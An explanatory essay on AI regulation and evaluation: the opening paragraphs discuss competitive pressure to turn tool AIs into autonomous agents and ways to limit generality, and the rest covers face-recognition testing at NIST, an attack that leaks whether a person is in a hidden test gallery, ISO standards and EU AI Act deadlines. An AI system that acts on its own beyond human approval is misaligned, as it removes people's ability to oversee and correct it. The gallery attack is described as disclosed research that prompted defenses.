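The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies that let AI act will outcompete companies that make it wait for approval, because people slow a system down. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem should learn more than one that accepts whatever people give it. If so, a company that uses only tools will have less capable systems as well as slower ones.

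One reply is that laws can change which systems are profitable to build. Under Aguirre's liability rules, a developer that added autonomy to an already general and highly capable system could face claims for any harm it caused. Caps on computing would also encourage developers to connect smaller models that people can inspect instead of building one enormous model. These measures might work against companies that obey the law, but they would have to withstand a constant temptation to cheat.

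Another reply is that a system can act on its own and still be narrow. A boarding gate that acts on its own face matches is an agent in Karnofsky's sense, but it can only open or stay shut. Branwen's argument is a good reason to expect people to give tools more power to act, but a weaker reason to expect a face matcher to end up with its own goals.

The pressure matters most for tools that are already general. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Aguirre's possible approaches include training such systems to be poor at planning ahead or to avoid questions about what to do. A customer can turn a chatbot into an agent by writing a short program that carries out its suggestions, but can't turn a face matcher into a chatbot that way. A rule that limits generality should therefore be harder to get around than one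 that limits only autonomy, at least until someone connects the narrow system to a general one.

### When a narrow job needs broad knowledge

There is also pressure to make narrow systems less narrow. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally a narrow task, and that a relatively small AI system can do it fairly reliably. But a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive safely enough for public roads. It may have to recognize that a child could be following a ball into the street, or that a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light.

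Aguirre suggests that developers could spend half their computing budget on general training and the other half on making the model extremely good at a narrower range of tasks. This could reduce the unusual failures that come from knowing too little. But the model may keep abilities its job doesn't require, so a developer who broadens a system to make it more reliable could also weaken the argument based on its limited reach.

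In driving or medicine, a regulator may have to choose between a narrow system that fails in unusual situations and a broader one whose abilities are harder to limit. This trade-off hasn't come up yet in face recognition, because specialist algorithms still match faces better than general-purpose models do.

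## What evaluations of narrow systems should cover

A regulator who prefers narrow tools still has to decide what to test before allowing one. Face recognition has had more public testing than most narrow technologies, yet many of its worst unexpected failures involved combinations of people, photographs and settings that nobody had tested.

### A grid of conditions

Evaluation coverage is the share of the people, conditions, settings and uses met in practice that a test has examined. It helps to picture a grid in which six things vary:

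| What varies | Examples in face recognition | What NIST's face tests include |
|---|---|---|
| People | Age, sex, region of birth | 50 groups for false matches |
| Input conditions | Light, head angle, masks | Several kinds of photograph, and masks drawn by software |
| Settings | Gallery, threshold, camera | NIST's own galleries and thresholds, not a customer's |
| Opponents | Morphs, silicone masks | Attacks that testers already know about |
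| Users | Reviewers, investigators | Nobody, because the tests end with the software's output |
| Time | Years between photographs, new software versions | Photographs up to 18 years apart, and any version a developer submits |

The grid grows quickly. Suppose a tester takes NIST's 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes) and wants separate results for four kinds of photograph and five lengths of time between photographs:

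5 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 cells

For its comparison of groups, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to support that figure as an upper limit in a single cell needs

3 / 0.00003 = 100,000

independent comparisons without a false match. All 1,000 cells would take 100 million. If nobody may appear in two comparisons in the same cell, each cell needs photographs of 200,000 people. The 50 groups then need 10 million people between them, even if the same people supply every kind of photograph. Few collections are likely to include 200,000 West African women over 65.

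Some cells would also pass by luck. If the true rate in every cell were just above the limit, about 50 of the 1,000 cells (5 percent) would still show no false matches. To be 95 percent confident in all 1,000 limits at once, the tester has to cut the chance of a lucky pass in each cell to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The natural logarithm of 0.00005 is about −9.9, so the tester needs 9.9/0.00003, or about 330,000, comparisons per cell.

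Misses take less data to bound because operators tolerate more of them. Setting an upper limit of 1 percent on FNMR takes 300 genuine pairs per cell with no misses, or 300,000 pairs for the whole grid. Even so, NIST's summary of differences in misses compares only the five regions, not all 50 groups.

These 1,000 cells cover only people, photographs and time. Adding three settings, four kinds of attack and two levels of reviewer training would raise the total to 24,000.

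### Shortcuts through the grid

A tester could vary one factor at a time, testing 5 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 21 values instead of 1,000 combinations. This works if the separate effects combine in a simple way.

Differences measured for one demographic factor at a time can sometimes predict the difference for several factors combined. The Federation of American Scientists looked at the ten leading algorithms in NIST's results from March 2025. On average, false match rates were about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. If these effects multiply, the rate for old West African women should be about 307 times the rate for young Eastern European men (23 × 4.6 × 2.9). For the top algorithm, the measured ratio between West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged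 35 to 50 was 358. The estimate is surprisingly close, although the age groups don't match exactly and rates for small groups are noisy.

Multiplying the effect of a mask in one photograph by itself does not predict the effect of masks in both. A mask in one photograph made false matches slightly less common, but masks in both made them 10 to 100 times as common with most algorithms.

Testers can use single-factor tests to estimate results for most combinations of conditions, but they should test some combinations directly, especially those that many people will encounter or where an error would do the most harm. They should also publish a list of the combinations they did not test, so that buyers don't assume those are safe.

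An operator's own test can be much smaller, because one site has one gallery, one threshold and perhaps one type of camera. To support an FPIR limit of 1 percent, an airport must search for 300 different people who aren't in its gallery and get no false positives. Doing this separately for ten groups of travelers takes 3,000 searches. That is a lot of work for an airport, but far less than 100 million comparisons, and the result applies to the system the airport uses.

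### Were the failures known before wide use?

Companies were selling face recognition by 2000, but the Federation of American Scientists dates its rapid adoption to the advances of the mid-2010s. The next table compares that date with when researchers publicly measured the main failures and when developers fixed them. "By" means an earlier date is possible.

| Failure | Wide use | Public measurement | Repair |
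|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups in one-to-one checks | Mid-2010s | By 2003 for age and sex, by 2011 for origin | Partial |
| Differences between groups in false positives in searches | Mid-2010s | 2019 | By 2019, in a few algorithms |
| Misses after years of aging | Mid-2010s | By 2018 | By 2026, for adults and in the best algorithms |
| Misses caused by masks | Mid-2010s | By 2020 | Late 2020, in part |
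| Matching identical twins to each other | Mid-2010s | By 2022 | None |
| Accepting morphs | Mid-2010s | By 2020 | Partial, using separate detectors |
| High FPIR for Black women in Britain's Police National Database | 2021, for the algorithm concerned | December 2025 | Replacement bought by December 2025 |

Researchers knew about some of these failures before face recognition was widely used. They had measured differences between groups in one-to-one checks, and had been studying how well systems tell twins apart since about 2010. But this knowledge didn't lead to early repairs, and no one measured group differences in searches until years after police had begun to rely on searches.

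The last row is the most discouraging. NIST warned about differences in false positives in 2019, two years before the British database got its new algorithm. The Home Office's own tests found a problem in 2022, after the algorithm was in use, and the public learned of it three years later. Knowing that a kind of system can fail in a certain way is of little use if nobody tests the particular system being installed for that failure.

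The table can't show what share of failures people catch in time. If a developer found a serious fault and fixed it before selling the product, the fault probably left no public record. The table also omits failures that nobody has found yet.

### What NIST's program does well and what it misses

Four features of NIST's program are worth copying in other fields: NIST tests sealed software, keeps the test photographs hidden from developers, accepts entries continuously, and publishes results for each named algorithm.

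Together these features also let people check whether a problem is getting better, which a single test of each company's best product can't show. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading algorithms that NIST had tested under the same conditions since 2018. It found that some developers had greatly reduced the differences between groups, while others had made no progress or had made them worse.

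The program's gaps mostly result from limits on what NIST can obtain. NIST tests the software that developers choose to submit, so it misses cloud services and companies that don't enter. It also doesn't normally see which version a customer installs, what threshold the customer chooses, or what happens to the people the software returns as possible matches.

Its demographic tests also leave out surveillance footage, which is used in many of the hardest police searches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, there is no large collection of such images with known identities and demographic labels. Some evidence suggests that differences between groups grow as the images get harder, but testers can't measure this well without the labels.

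Companies may have better information from their customers. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that, in practice, error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of only about 1.5. That would be reassuring, but it is a private remark by someone with an interest in the answer. The company could settle the matter by letting an outsider examine its data.

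The automatic labeling method of Knott and colleagues avoids the need for secret test data. It uses photographs that appeared on the web shortly before the test, so the systems are unlikely to have trained on them, and anyone can repeat the process with newer photographs. The method is cheap, but it favors clear pictures of famous people, partly because it drops pictures in which any service finds more than one face. It would complement NIST's tests well but couldn't replace them.

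### How a published score can expose hidden data

Testing sealed software on hidden photographs also creates a privacy risk. In *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data*, Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues (2025) explain how someone could use NIST's published results to find out whether a particular person is in its hidden gallery.

Suppose an attacker wants to know about a man named Bob. The attacker submits software that carries Bob's photograph and follows these steps:

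1. Search the gallery for Bob.
2. If Bob is there, use a good algorithm for the rest of the test.
3. If he isn't, use a bad one.

NIST runs the software and publishes its accuracy. The software's match score indicates whether the person being searched for is in the gallery, the set of photos it searches.

Goldberg and colleagues simulated the attack with public photographs of celebrities and the open-source model ArcFace, rather than trying it on NIST. It correctly identified 98 of 100 people who were in the gallery, without wrongly identifying anyone who wasn't. The attack reveals only that a person is in the gallery, but if the gallery is a collection of mugshots, that can reveal an arrest. The researchers told NIST, which took steps to make the attack harder.

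A common defense is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a published result to hide the effect of any one person's data. If each person can change only one answer out of a million, a tiny amount of noise is enough. In this attack, though, Bob's presence changes almost every answer. The noise would have to be about as large as the difference between a good algorithm and a bad one, so the published scores would be useless for choosing between them.

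Goldberg and colleagues found a similar problem with fraud detectors, which often judge an account by its links to other accounts. None of the existing differential privacy methods they tried kept the results accurate enough to be useful. A testing body may therefore have to inspect the software it receives, limit who can submit it, or publish less detail.

### A standard for comparing groups

Testers who want to measure differences between groups can follow ISO/IEC 19795-10, which ISO published in October 2024. It applies to laboratory tests of algorithms, trials with volunteers and systems already in use.

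The standard covers the whole testing process, including how to choose groups, set a threshold, calculate uncertainty and work out how many people are needed. It also requires testers to report the intended use, the people tested and the policy for setting the threshold. This should make it harder for a company to advertise equal error rates without saying which groups it compared.

ISO gives two ways to describe a gap between groups. If one group's FNMR is 10 percent and another's is 20 percent, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Readers need both, because a ratio alone doesn't show how common the errors are.

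Within the grid, the standard mainly covers people. It discusses sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. It doesn't explicitly discuss makeup, masks, injuries or disabilities, although ISO recognizes that they can affect performance. The standard also gives no guidance on finding the cause of a difference in performance. ISO has listed it as due for revision since January 2025.

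### What European law requires, and when

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on some biometric systems, but most of those duties don't apply yet.

| Date | What applies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk biometric systems |
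| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, the bans already in force cover untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases. They also cover real-time face recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions.

The European Union's duties for high-risk biometric systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

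Once the requirements take effect, developers will have to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces that part of the law. The article sets no maximum error rate. Developers will have to declare their systems' accuracy and how they measured it, and make the systems resistant to faults and attacks.

The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. For face recognition, these would presumably include masks and poor light. Developers must give results for particular groups "when appropriate", which leaves room for argument about how many of these results they must report.

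Biometric systems face stricter checks than other uses on the same high-risk list, such as hiring software, which developers can assess themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43*, in a version that predates the 2026 changes, requires an outside assessment of biometric systems if the official European standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully applied them. As of October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

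The exemption for older systems lets a developer keep selling a model without meeting the new duties if it sells even one unit before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but those for private buyers have no deadline. The exemption could give developers a reason not to update an old algorithm, even though newer ones usually make fewer errors.

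Many face recognition systems fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's guide *Biometrics* classifies a stadium's system as high-risk if it identifies offenders from security footage after an incident, but not if it checks faces at the entrance against a list of banned fans, because visitors actively step in front of the camera. Yet a false match at the entrance could keep an innocent fan out. Phone unlocking and age estimation also fall outside the high-risk category.

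Britain is at an earlier stage and has not yet passed its planned law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will cover other public bodies as well as the police, and will include measures to make the approaches of police and private companies more consistent.

### Testing in other narrow fields

A few other narrow fields have comparable tests. NIST has run evaluations of speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices, since 1996. CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, has run every two years since 1994. Its organizers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so contestants can't look up the answers. Goldberg and colleagues also mention tests on private data for biometric identification in India and for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam.

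In these fields, testers can keep the correct answers hidden and then use them to score the results. Many medical tasks have correct answers too, but hospitals hold their records separately and may define the same disease differently. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to Epic's sepsis model before the University of Michigan published its independent test. For software that predicts crime or job performance, even the recorded answers may be misleading. Police records, for example, show who was arrested rather than who committed a crime.

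The timing of the AI Act gives some support to the suspicion that attention to general-purpose models has left narrow systems untested. The Act's main duties for high-risk biometric systems will take effect more than two years after its rules for general-purpose models did. But the European Commission organized its original 2021 proposal around the risks of particular uses, and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later.

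However, the delay for biometric systems came largely from missing standards and unprepared national authorities. General-purpose models don't have official European standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any. Developers of these models rely on a code of practice instead.

The biggest gaps in testing also predate chatbots, so chatbots can't have caused them. British police have been able to search faces in their national database for more than a decade, and Epic's sepsis model was already in use before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, NIST has published large tests of morph detectors and of defenses against masks and pictures. There is good evidence that many narrow systems go into use without enough testing, but little evidence that general-purpose models are the reason. More likely causes are that testing is expensive, good test data is hard to get,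 and buyers often don't have to ask for results.
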